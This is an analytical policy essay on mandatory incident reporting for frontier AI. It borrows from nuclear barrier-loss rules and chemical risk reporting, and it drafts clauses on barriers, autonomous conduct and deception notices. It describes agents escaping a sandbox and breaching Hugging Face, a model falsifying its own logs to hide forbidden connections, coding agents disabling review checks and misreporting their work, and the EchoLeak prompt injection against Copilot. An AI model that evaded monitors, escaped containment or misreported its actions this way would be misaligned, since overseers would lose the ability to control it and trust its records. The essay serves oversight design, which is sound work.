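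Once workers found the cavity, the plant had to report it within hours because a main safety barrier was plainly degraded. But the corrosion had probably been under way for years, with warning signs such as acid deposits on the lid and filters that clogged unusually often. The NRC had asked plants of this type to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse run until February 2002.

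The NRC later estimated that the corroded lid and other faults at the plant had raised the probability of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, which made them a significant precursor. In 2006 the plant's operator agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

The deadline for the written report runs from discovery, and the deadlines for the calls run from the occurrence. But an operator cannot call about a cavity it has not found, so neither regulation made the operator find the cavity sooner. An AI rule would have the same gap, because a developer that never tests whether its monitoring detects false log entries will have no failure to report. The reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to test each barrier regularly.

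### A barrier-loss rule for AI

An AI version would need a list of barriers, a rule for reporting the loss of any one, and, eventually, failure probabilities. Four barriers cover most of what developers now rely on:

| Barrier | Its function | An example of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model unlikely to attempt serious misconduct | The model attempts it more often than the limit the developer set |
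| Monitoring | Records what the model does and alerts staff | The model writes false entries in its log |
| Containment | Keeps the model away from systems it should not reach | A faulty setup leaves a sandbox open to the internet |
| Human response | Stops the model after an alert | Staff see the alert and let the run continue |

Each developer would have to specify when a barrier counts as working. This is easiest for containment, because a sandbox either blocks a connection or does not. Training is the hardest case, since no model behaves perfectly and a rule without a limit would require a report for every lapse. Reactor licenses set written operating limits, so staff can compare a pump's output with a number instead of debating whether the pump is good enough.

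Another NRC rule shows how to use such a list. Fuel-processing plants must identify the "items relied on for safety" in a written safety analysis. If an event leaves none of these items available in an accident sequence that the plant has analyzed, the NRC requires a report, and the deadline is one hour, as FindLaw reproduces it. An AI rule could likewise use a short deadline when no barrier remains and a longer one when a single barrier fails:

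> A developer must keep a list of the barriers it relies on to prevent a frontier model from causing serious harm, and must define when each one is working. It must report within 15 days of discovering that a listed barrier failed, or would have failed if needed, whether or not harm followed. If no listed barrier remains against a serious harm, it must report within 24 hours. The developer need not report the failure of one component if a backup within the same barrier was working, unless the model caused the failure or the same cause could disable the backup. Each report must state which other barriers were working at the time.

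Under this rule, the developer of the model that falsified its log while tidying code would have to report the loss of monitoring. The developer would not have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, as California's deception clause requires, or predict what the model would do next time. In the Hugging Face case, the first report would have been due after an agent reached the internet without permission in late May, well before the breach.

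The rule is broader than a behavior trigger because a barrier can fail without the model doing anything. If an engineer finds that a sandbox has been open to the internet for a week, that condition is reportable even if no model used the opening. The rule is narrower in another respect, since a model that defrauds a pensioner at a user's request may not defeat any of the listed barriers. A harm trigger would still have to cover that loss.

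Reporting rules need careful wording about tests. The NRC does not require a report when a safety system activates as part of a planned test, but a failure that a test reveals can still be reportable. Its 2024 list includes a relief valve that did not open during routine testing. By analogy, a developer would not have to report that its monitor raised an alarm in a drill, but would have to report a drill that revealed that the monitor it uses in ordinary work had missed a model sending data to an outside server.

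Nuclear rules already name functions, which partly answers the objection that reactors have standard parts while AI developers build their safeguards differently and change them often. Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for licensing reactors, keeps the "could have prevented" condition and applies it to required safety functions (eCFR). An AI rule could likewise name a function such as "stop a model within ten minutes of an alert," and the rule could stay in force while a company replaces all the software that performs that function.

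### Why the probability has to wait

Reporting a lost barrier requires knowing a fact about the present, such as whether a monitor missed a command. Computing the conditional probability of an accident also requires the failure rate of every remaining barrier and a fairly complete list of the ways an accident could happen.

Nuclear analysts have decades of records on how often diesel generators fail to start. Most of these generators are similar across plants, and testing one does not change how well it performs. AI developers have the advantage of being able to run far more tests. If a monitor had no failures in about 3,000 trials, a company could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, and it could run that many trials in a day.

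But the figure would apply only to attempts like those in the trials. A model may hold back if it detects a test, and the next model may use a method that the trials didn't include. The company may also replace the model before recording enough real failures to check the estimate.

Suppose a model has already attempted something dangerous, so training has failed to prevent the attempt. Reasonable engineers might put the chance that containment fails at anywhere from 1% to 30%, the chance that monitoring misses the attempt at 1% to 50%, and the chance that people respond too late at 5% to 50%. Even if the three are independent, the conditional probability of harm is somewhere between 5 in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05) and 75,000 in a million (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5), a 15,000-fold range. The NRC's threshold of 1,000 in a million falls within that range, so an official could not use the calculation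 to decide whether the event was significant. An AI authority would also have to set its own thresholds, because serious harm from a model is not a single physical outcome like core damage.

The authority can still collect the data a later calculation would need. Reports of which barriers failed, which held and how staff discovered the failures would gradually provide failure counts. Until then, an official can rank events by how many independent barriers remained, which is crude but does not require inventing probabilities.

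### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if one barrier's failure does not make the next barrier more likely to fail. A deceptive model could break this assumption in a way a worn pump does not, because it may search for weaknesses in the remaining barriers.

If each of the four barriers fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 100 million. But if a training failure produces a model that is skilled at deception and gets past each of the other three barriers half the time, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 800. A company that multiplied the failure rates from four separate tests would then underestimate the chance that all four fail by a factor of 125,000.

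The barriers also depend on each other by design. People respond to the monitor's output, so a model that falsifies the log the monitor reads defeats both the monitor and the human response. This is a reason not to copy the NRC's exception for dependencies expected from an approved design. The NRC has reviewed the reactor's design, but nobody has done the equivalent for most AI safeguards, and a model may exploit an expected dependency.

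This objection seriously weakens any precise probability estimate, but it weakens the reporting rule less. If barriers tend to fail together, the first visible failure is stronger evidence of danger, and an authority has more reason to hear about it. Nuclear regulators already apply this reasoning to shared faults in their rules on single causes.

As with a behavior trigger, a developer has nothing to report if the model hides the failure. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping at least one record that the model cannot alter, such as a log of network traffic on a separate machine, and comparing it regularly with the model's account.

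## Separating what a user asked for from what the model did on its own

Under a barrier-loss rule, a developer reports that a safeguard failed, regardless of who or what defeated it. An authority that wants a record of misaligned behavior also needs to know whether a person asked for what the model did.

If a definition doesn't separate what the user asked for from what the model did on its own, every case of misuse goes into the same register. The model that wrote the fraudster's letter did what its user asked, and many such cases could make it hard to find the one in which a model falsified its log. But a definition that excludes whatever a user requested can leave out too much. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to fill an empty flat by Friday, and the agent uses a leaked password to delete a rival's listings. The definition might exclude the deletion because the landlord asked for a tenant.

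### The wording in two bills

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed in September 2024, listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one category of reportable safety incident. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, uses the same words. Both bills had separate categories for stolen or escaped model weights, critical failures of controls, and unauthorized use, so misuse could be reportable under its own heading.

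The bills differed in other ways:

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk qualifier | The incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | The incident "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
| Critical harm | Mainly mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or crimes |
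| Unauthorized use | Only to cause or materially enable critical harm | Any, if it meets the risk qualifier |
| Critical harm that has already happened | No separate category | Reportable by itself |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |

SB 53 leaves open whether an incident must increase the risk or whether revealing the risk is enough. The risk qualifier in New York's June wording covers an incident that only reveals a risk, such as a falsified log on an isolated server, but SB 1047's similar qualifier arguably does not.

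SB 1047 was also ambiguous about what had to be autonomous. It covered an incident that increased the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of" the listed conduct. Inside Global Tech reads that phrase as describing how the future harm would occur. On that reading, an engineer who accidentally deleted a model's monitoring software could cause a reportable incident before the model did anything. New York avoided this ambiguity by requiring the incident itself to be "of the following kinds".

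Neither bill defined "user", required deception, or excluded conduct during an evaluation.

### What replaced this wording in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the June definition with California's four categories, including the deception clause. The signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, gives no reason for dropping the test of what a user requested. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as a way to ease compliance across states.

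The amended law mentions a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" only in the definition of catastrophic risk, so the evasion itself is not reportable. Open sabotage of a developer's safety tests could have met the June definition, but the new definition generally leaves it out.

The deception clause also applies regardless of who wanted the deception. If a user tells a model to disguise its answers so that the developer's filters miss them, the model is deceiving its developer at the user's request, and the developer has to report it if the risk is high enough. New York therefore replaced an imperfect distinction between misuse and autonomous conduct with a clause that doesn't distinguish between them.

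### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He did not name the pathways in that remark, but two of the bill's categories fit the breach if the models met its thresholds for computing power and training cost.

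The clearer category is a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox. The category applies regardless of who gave the agents their task.

The category for autonomous conduct also fits because no user requested the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had set the task itself. This holds even if a developer counts as a user when it runs its own model, since OpenAI had requested attacks only on assigned programs. OpenAI later concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which is consistent with both categories.

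The risk qualifier is harder to satisfy, because OpenAI could argue that the breach revealed an existing danger without adding to it. But agents with working credentials on another company's servers were more dangerous than the same agents in a sandbox, at least until Hugging Face locked them out. SB 1047 did not require the increase to be material. Wiener is therefore probably right, though a court could have disagreed about the qualifier. The June version of New York's bill would have covered the breach more easily, because evidence of an increased risk was enough.

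A July report would have given California little information beyond what soon became public. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company's public disclosure. A report about the agent that reached the internet in late May would have been more useful, but it is less certain that this episode met the risk qualifier.

### Four cases that a request test handles badly

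The landlord's agent chose an unlawful means to a goal the landlord had set. Whether it acted on its own depends on how broadly one describes the "behavior". If the behavior is finding a tenant, the landlord requested it, and deleting the rival's listings does not count as autonomous. If each step is a separate behavior, the landlord requested almost none of them, and even routine steps such as opening a web page count as autonomous.

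Hidden text in an email or web page can also redirect an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

The user did not request the disclosure, but it is odd to call the agent's conduct autonomous when an outsider directed it. Since neither bill defined "user", a developer could argue that the attacker was one. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from trusted requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The second explanation is closer to misaligned behavior, but public information does not show which is correct. It makes sense to record such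 an event as a compromise, separately from both misuse and the model's own conduct. Pustozerova and colleagues add that security reports need more information about the attacker than safety reports do.

The word "user" is a problem when the developer gives the task. The June RAISE Act referred elsewhere to a model evading "its large developer or user", which suggests that the two are different parties. On a literal reading, everything a model does in its developer's own training and testing would then be "other than at the request of a user", even work it does exactly as told, and only the risk qualifier would keep that work out of the register. OpenAI's account of the breach has a better phrase, "dangerous actions that no human directed", which works whether the human is a customer or an employee.

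The last case involves many agents. Suppose one agent posts that it needs access to a server, another finds a password, and a third logs in. No person told any of them to break in, but the third agent acted on a request from the first. If agents can count as "users", a group of them could make any conduct count as requested by asking each other for it. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every component performs as expected but the interaction between components causes a failure, so judging each agent separately could miss the incident.

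The Hugging Face breach also shows that the original instructions cannot fully explain what a group of agents does. Hundreds joined the attack, but Wijk and colleagues quote one that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

### Authorization, foreseeability and explicit instructions

Three other tests could replace the request test. Under an authorization test, conduct is the model's own if it goes beyond what the person who set the task permitted. A foreseeability test depends on whether that person could reasonably have expected the conduct, and an explicit-instruction test depends on whether the model broke a stated rule.

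| Test | Evidence needed | Cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The task, later messages, and who sent them | It may exclude the landlord's agent, and it is unclear about tasks from developers or other agents |
| Authorization | Permissions, the identity used for each action, and the limits of the task | It treats hidden-text attacks as the model's own conduct, and can miss a group whose members each stay within their permissions |
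| Foreseeability | Earlier incidents, test results, and what the person knew about the model | It excludes known types of misbehavior, including attacks through hidden text |
| Explicit instruction | The exact rules in force at the time | It misses the landlord's agent if nobody had prohibited using leaked passwords, and it counts trivial disobedience |

Foreseeability is the worst basis for a reporting duty. If developers had to report only behavior they could not have foreseen, those with a long record of failures would have less to report, because frequent misbehavior is easier to foresee. After seeing an agent reach the internet in May, OpenAI could have argued that the July escape was foreseeable. The test is more useful for assigning responsibility, and the June RAISE Act used it that way. The Act counted a harm inflicted by another person against the developer only if, among other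 conditions, that person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of the developer's activities.

The authorization test handles the landlord's agent better than the other tests do, because a landlord who asks for a tenant has not permitted a break-in. It also works for developers, who permit some actions during testing and prohibit others. But an agent often has permission to do more than its task requires. A programmer may let a coding assistant edit every file in a project without agreeing to let it delete a failing test.

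A workable definition could start from authorization, use explicit instructions as evidence of its limits, and give misuse and compromise their own headings:

> Conduct is a model's own if it goes beyond what the people directing the model have permitted. The developer is one of these people when it sets the task. Permission to pursue a goal covers the ordinary steps toward it, but not acting unlawfully, breaking a stated rule, or defeating a safeguard. Instructions from another AI system, or in text the model finds while working, do not count as permission. If several agents contribute to a result, the developer must assess their conduct together. A harmful act that a user expressly requested is misuse, even if the developer had prohibited it. An act that an outsider caused by planting instructions is a compromise.

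Under this definition, the landlord's agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on their own. The fraudster's letter is misuse, and EchoLeak is a compromise. People would still dispute what counts as "ordinary steps", since programmers sometimes delete obsolete tests. The definition sorts events only by who directed them, so a law would still need a severity threshold to determine which ones a developer must report.

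### The records needed to apply the line

To classify the landlord's case, an investigator would need the landlord's exact words, the developer's standing instructions, the page where the agent found the password, and a record of what the agent did next. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs of this kind, with timestamps and identifiers, along with the model's written reasoning. They group the causes of incidents into the system's design, the context in which it worked, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. The written reasoning can help identify all three kinds of cause, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

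A list of an agent's actions may not be enough. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that "clicked on a certain region of the webpage" means little to an investigator, who needs to know that the agent clicked "approve". They would also record who started the task, how agents passed it on, and whose identity the agent used for each tool call. They recommend documenting both how much autonomy the designers intended and how much the agent had in practice. A person who approved the harmful step may have meant to authorize it, or may have clicked without understanding it.

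Providers may not keep these records long enough. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. The EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it does not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory, or delegation. They add that six months may be too short to cover a compromise that develops gradually.

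Sometimes the developer never had records of what the user asked for. Nobody identified the operator of the agent that published a post attacking a software maintainer, so the operator's instructions couldn't be checked. Hochul's memo addresses a similar problem. When an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the original developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model. A drafter who separates misuse from autonomous conduct should include a similar duty, because a developer without records could choose whichever label avoids a report.

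Even with good records, classifying an incident can take time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether copies of a model colluded. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Both bills allowed 72 hours for reporting, so a developer would often have to classify the incident provisionally and correct the report later.

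## Deciding how much evidence should start the duty to report

A developer usually has to report an event before fully understanding it, and the wording of the duty determines how much evidence triggers it. A developer that must report what it suspects will file sooner, and be wrong more often, than one that must report only what it can show.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Suppose an agent's log does not match what the agent did. Under California's deception clause, the developer has to decide whether the model wrote the false entries, whether it was being deceptive, and whether its conduct shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The clause has other elements, but these three depend most on evidence. Under a broader behavior trigger, the developer would have to decide whether the conduct was misaligned, instead of whether it was deceptive.

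Engineers can often establish who wrote a log's entries by comparing the log with an independent record. Deception is harder to establish because it depends on why the model wrote them, and the risk of catastrophe is partly a forecast. It would make sense to require the most evidence about the conduct and the least about the risk. The state laws come close to the opposite, because they require the conduct to "demonstrate" the risk.

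Applying one standard to all three questions together is also stricter than applying it to each separately. If a developer thinks each answer is 70% likely to be yes, and the answers are independent, the chance that all three are yes is only 34% (0.7³). The real figure would be higher, since a model that deceives its developer is more likely to be dangerous. A drafter should specify whether the standard applies to each question or to all three together.

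### From suspicion to demonstration

The EU and state wordings fall at different points on a scale from weak to strong:

| Standard | What the developer needs | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that make the event a real possibility | EU code of practice, for a causal link between the model and a harm |
| Reasonable belief | Enough evidence for a careful person to think that the event happened | New York and Illinois, for the start of the 72 hours |
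| Discovery | The event happened, and the developer has found this out | California, for the start of the 15 days |
| Demonstration | Facts that show the point to someone else | All three states, for catastrophic risk |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, a standard of evidence between suspicion and belief. Discovery is a stricter standard than reasonable belief because the event must actually have happened.

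A law's position on this scale can be misleading because the laws require evidence of different things. The EU's standards are weak, but they concern the cause of a harm that has already occurred. New York's standard of reasonable belief looks weak too, but the developer must believe that the conduct demonstrates an increased risk.

### The circularity objection

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws require developers to know too much before filing. Often nobody can tell whether an incident was deceptive, or indicates a higher risk, without more information, and reporting is supposed to produce that information.

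The Hugging Face breach fits this objection well, since the falsified transcripts may have gone unrecognized until outsiders investigated. But OpenAI already had the transcripts and could have examined them without filing a report, so the requirement is not strictly circular. The problem is that a developer that never investigates may never learn enough to be required to report.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveals failures of safety and security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be required. They would keep today's narrower categories for more onerous disclosures. The Hugging Face breach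 would clearly qualify under this approach, without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and a law with that purpose should not require strong evidence before the first report. But Arnold and Llerena's alternative is weak as a legal test, because a developer would have to guess what officials already know, and one whose models often misbehave could call the next episode unsurprising. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to refine the scope by rule, partly because some events become less informative once people understand them. Their principle would work better as an instruction to that agency than as a test for developers.

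### The case for a stricter standard

A company that risks a $1 million penalty for not reporting needs to know what it must report. Under a vague standard, it might not learn whether a strange log justified suspicion until the state seeks a penalty. The company's safest response is to report every strange log, but those reports would give the authority little useful information.

Defining terms clearly can also take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticizes a proposed federal framework, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" to the terms of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, the incidents it covers still had no settled definition.

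I think this is a good argument against vague standards but a weaker one against low ones. The standard "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is both high and vague, while "the log omits a command that an independent record shows" is low but fairly clear. A drafter can lower the standard without making it vaguer by listing facts that are enough for suspicion.

### Evidence of risk under the Toxic Substances Control Act

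Since 1977, US chemical companies have had to report evidence of risk even if nobody has been hurt. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. An increase in tumors among laboratory rats can be enough. The duty doesn't apply to someone who knows that the agency has already been adequately informed.

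EPA wrote in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) that reasonable support for a conclusion "usually precedes the conclusion". The agency had found companies "wrongly discounting" serious findings because they weighed all the evidence about risk before deciding whether to report. It tells companies to consider how serious an effect is and how likely it is to occur, but to give exposure less weight when the effect is more serious. For cancer and birth defects, EPA presumes that people are exposed if the chemical is on the market.

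This does not make every suspicion reportable. Under EPA's 2003 guidance, the evidence need not be conclusive about the risk, but it should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical". An equivalent AI rule would require fairly good evidence that the model caused the false entries, but much less evidence that they could lead to a catastrophe.

Under the 2003 guidance, a company obtains information when any employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does, and the company then has 30 days to report it. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers, adds that companies have no duty to search for information, but negligence or deliberate avoidance does not excuse them. Under a similar AI rule, OpenAI could not have argued in July that only its on-call staff knew about the agents' message-passing in June.

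Some of the EPA's reporting thresholds are numerical. If an oral dose below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals, the company should report the result without considering exposure. Between 50 and 500, the company considers exposure, and above 500 the result is not reportable. There is no comparable measure of deception by AI, but a regulator could sort conduct in the same way. Falsifying a security log could be reportable whatever the model had access to, while a false claim to have finished a task could be reportable only if staff relied on it to decide how closely to supervise the model.

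### What the chemical audit program brought in

In 1991, after several enforcement cases, the EPA invited companies to search their files for studies they should have reported. Participants would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. Some companies complained that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, but the agency denied it.

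The EPA also worried about defensive filing. Its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) states that the agency did not want companies to see a "data dump" as their best strategy. The agency promised a guide based on about 150 past submissions, agreed to review difficult cases supplied by industry, and dropped a term that would have had participants admit a violation.

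EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* counts 19,250 initial submissions from 1977 to November 2013. About 10,500 of them, more than half, followed the audit program, an average of about 85 for each of the program's 123 participants.

The figure suggests that many companies had withheld information under the ordinary duty, but it doesn't prove that all 10,500 submissions were overdue. A company reached the penalty cap after 167 animal studies and could then add more for free. Below the cap, each doubtful study cost at least $6,000, which discouraged companies from submitting everything they had.

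Reports under section 8(e) have led to action. In the late 1990s, notices about PFOS, an ingredient of stain repellents, brought perfluorinated chemicals to the EPA's attention (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016, *Toxic Substances*). The US manufacturer then agreed to stop making PFOS, and the EPA restricted about 270 related chemicals. But by then PFOS was already present in people and wildlife worldwide, so the notices did not give an early warning.

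### What can count as evidence of deception

An AI developer can't run a standard toxicity test, so it has to combine several kinds of evidence, each of which has serious limits as of 2026.

Action logs are the best evidence of what a model did, but after the Hugging Face breach a developer should rely on them only if they match a record that the model could not alter. Even an accurate log doesn't show why the model acted.

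A model's written reasoning can provide evidence of its motive. If a model writes that it will change an entry so that the monitor misses a command, the developer has strong evidence of deception. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence of innocence, because the reasoning may leave out the real motive.

Repeating the run helps rule out a one-off fault, but rare conduct can be hard to reproduce. If a model falsifies its log in 1% of runs, there is a 67% chance that 40 new runs will contain no false entries (0.99⁴⁰). Reproducing the conduct is not conclusive either, because software bugs also recur. Varying the conditions is more informative, since it can show whether the model writes false entries mainly when accurate ones would count against it.

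Interpretability research examines the activity inside a model instead of its output. Researchers might find that a pattern they associate with deception was active when the model wrote a false entry. But the same pattern could appear when a model is only describing deception, and there is no generally accepted error rate for classifying incidents this way. Such findings can support a report, but a law should not require them before the duty to report begins.

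### One log over thirty days

Suppose a frontier developer uses an agent to test the defenses of its own network. On day 1, an engineer finds 14 connections to a forbidden server in the network record, while the agent's log shows routine commands at those times. The agent may have falsified its log, or the logging software may have failed.

By day 10, engineers have run the task 40 more times. In half the runs, the agent had a reason to contact the forbidden server. It wrote false entries in 6 of those 20 runs and in none of the other 20. If false entries were equally likely in both groups, all six runs with false entries would fall in the first group only about 1% of the time. This is a partial reproduction, because no run had as many false entries as the original. The new runs may fall under the evaluation exception, since the engineers designed them to elicit the behavior, but they are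 still evidence about the original event.

On day 30, the engineers disagree about the explanation. Some think the agent was hiding the connections, citing a line in its reasoning about keeping the log "clean". Others think training penalized error messages in logs, so the agent learned to replace any line that would contain one, and connections to the forbidden server usually produce errors.

| Standard | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
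|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Duty begins | Duty continues | Duty continues |
| Reasonable belief | No duty: a software fault is about as likely | Duty probably begins, if the developer also believes that the risk has risen | Same as day 10: the new doubt comes too late to prevent the duty |
| Discovery | Duty begins only if finding the facts is enough | Arguable | Arguable: the developer has not established deception |
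| Demonstration | No duty | No duty | No duty while the explanation is in dispute |

Under New York's rule, a report would be due on day 13 if the developer held the necessary belief on day 10. California's deadline would be day 16 if finding the mismatch counts as discovering the incident, and day 25 if the partial reproduction does. If the developer must first establish deception, California's 15-day period would not have started by day 30. In each state, the developer could also argue that nothing demonstrates an increased catastrophic risk. The EU rules would probably not require a report on any of these days, because nobody suffered a listed harm and the agent did not breach the network's security.

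The dispute matters less to an authority than to the developer's engineers. Under either explanation, the agent writes false entries when it contacts a forbidden server, so the developer cannot rely on that log.

### A short notice, then findings

Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a fuller report once the event is over or officials ask for one, for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containing the event. The same arrangement would let a law use a low standard without requiring the developer to reach conclusions on the first day. For deception, it could read:

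> (a) A developer must send a notice when facts give reasonable grounds to suspect that a frontier model hid its conduct from the developer's staff or monitoring systems, or misrepresented it to them, outside a test designed to elicit this. A mismatch between a model's log and an independent record is enough, unless the developer has traced it to another cause. The notice is due within 72 hours after any employee who can understand the significance of the facts learns of them. (b) The notice must describe the model, the systems it could reach, and what the developer observed. It need not state whether the model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk has increased, and it is not an admission of either. (c) The developer must preserve that version of the model, its instructions and all related records. (d) Within 30 days of the notice, the developer must report separately on what happened,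 why, and what risk it reveals, with the evidence for and against each finding. If the cause is in dispute, the report must set out each explanation and how the developer will test it.

In the example, the notice would be due on day 4 and the findings by day 34. The findings would include both explanations and a way to choose between them, such as giving the agent permitted commands that fail and checking whether it hides those errors too. A fixed date is better than waiting for the event to be resolved, because engineers may never agree on why a model did something.

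Under California's reporting section, the first report includes an explanation of why the incident qualifies, and any amendment is optional. The proposed clause would move that explanation to the compulsory findings, which come later.

The notice should be short. EPA's 2026 filing on section 8(e) estimates that companies spend 27,608 hours a year on about 552 submissions, or about 50 hours each. A developer could not reasonably spend that long on every unexplained log entry, but it could describe a mismatch on one page.

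A developer should face a fine if it knew of a mismatch that it had not traced to another cause and sent no notice, or if it failed to deliver its findings. Reporting an honest suspicion that turns out to be wrong should carry no fine. If the engineers discover on day 12 that a faulty logging program caused the false entries, they can report that and close the case.

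## Keeping the number of reports usable

If the law requires a report on suspicion alone, many reports will start with a flag from an automated monitor. Monitors can flag far more agent runs than people have time to read, so the number of reports an authority receives depends on what steps the law requires between a flag and a report.

### An illustrative base-rate calculation

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day and seriously misbehave in 10 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the runs with serious misbehavior and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 real cases and about 1,000 harmless runs, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The monitor is rarely wrong about any single run, but there are so many harmless runs that its false flags outnumber the real cases.

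Now suppose a human reviewer confirms 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. A second reviewer does equally well, and 1 confirmed case in 10 is grave enough for the law to cover:

| Step | Real cases per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| First human review | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |
| Second, independent review | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95% |
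| Severity threshold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 95% |

This leaves about 26 events a month. If they come from four underlying flaws and the law lets the developer group them, the authority receives four reports a month instead of about 30,000 flags.

Human review is the only one of these steps that makes the reports more reliable. The severity threshold removes real cases along with false ones, and grouping changes only how many documents the authority receives. Review also takes the most labor. At 15 minutes per flag, the first review takes about 250 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 30 people.

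An automated flag with less than a 1% chance of being correct gives a developer little reason to suspect an incident, unlike a mismatch between a log and an independent record. A law should therefore specify that an automated flag alone does not start the duty to report. It should also set a deadline for reviewing flags, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by leaving flags unread.

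### How often agents misbehave in ordinary use

The calculation depends heavily on the true rate of misbehavior. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organization Transluce measured how often coding agents misbehaved in 8,600 real sessions, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its own staff's use. It found severe "monitor evasion", where the agent weakened a check on its work without permission, in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe overselling, where the agent misled the user about what it had done or verified, in 1.8%.

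One agent switched off a project's reviewer-approval requirement, merged its own code, and switched the requirement back on. Another tried to ask its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got only empty replies, and recorded decisions the user had never made.

A language model scored each session against written rules. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had significant consequences. A second model then argued against each severe finding before deciding whether to overturn it.

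If agents evaded monitoring in 1.9% of the million daily runs, the same monitor would flag about 17,100 real cases and 980 false ones, so about 95% of its flags would be real. The developer would have too many real cases, and a more accurate monitor would not help.

The 1.9% figure and the invented rate of 1 in 100,000 use different thresholds, so the first is not a measurement of the second. Merging unreviewed code is serious for a software project but usually far from catastrophic. Most of these agents also misled their users rather than the company that trained them, so California's deception clause would rarely apply.

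The figure also depends on who was in the sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions had no review for an agent to evade. The rate among sessions with a review would be higher and more useful to a regulator. Transluce also warns against using its data to compare models, because people gave different models different tasks.

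In the UK institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the Hugging Face breach, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries. Both counts come from hacking tests with the usual filters switched off, so they don't measure how often an agent misbehaves when a customer asks it to fix a website.

### What California learned from self-driving cars

California tried something close to a behavior trigger for self-driving cars. Companies testing them had to report each "disengagement", when the car left autonomous mode, whether or not anyone was hurt. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has now dropped this requirement, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

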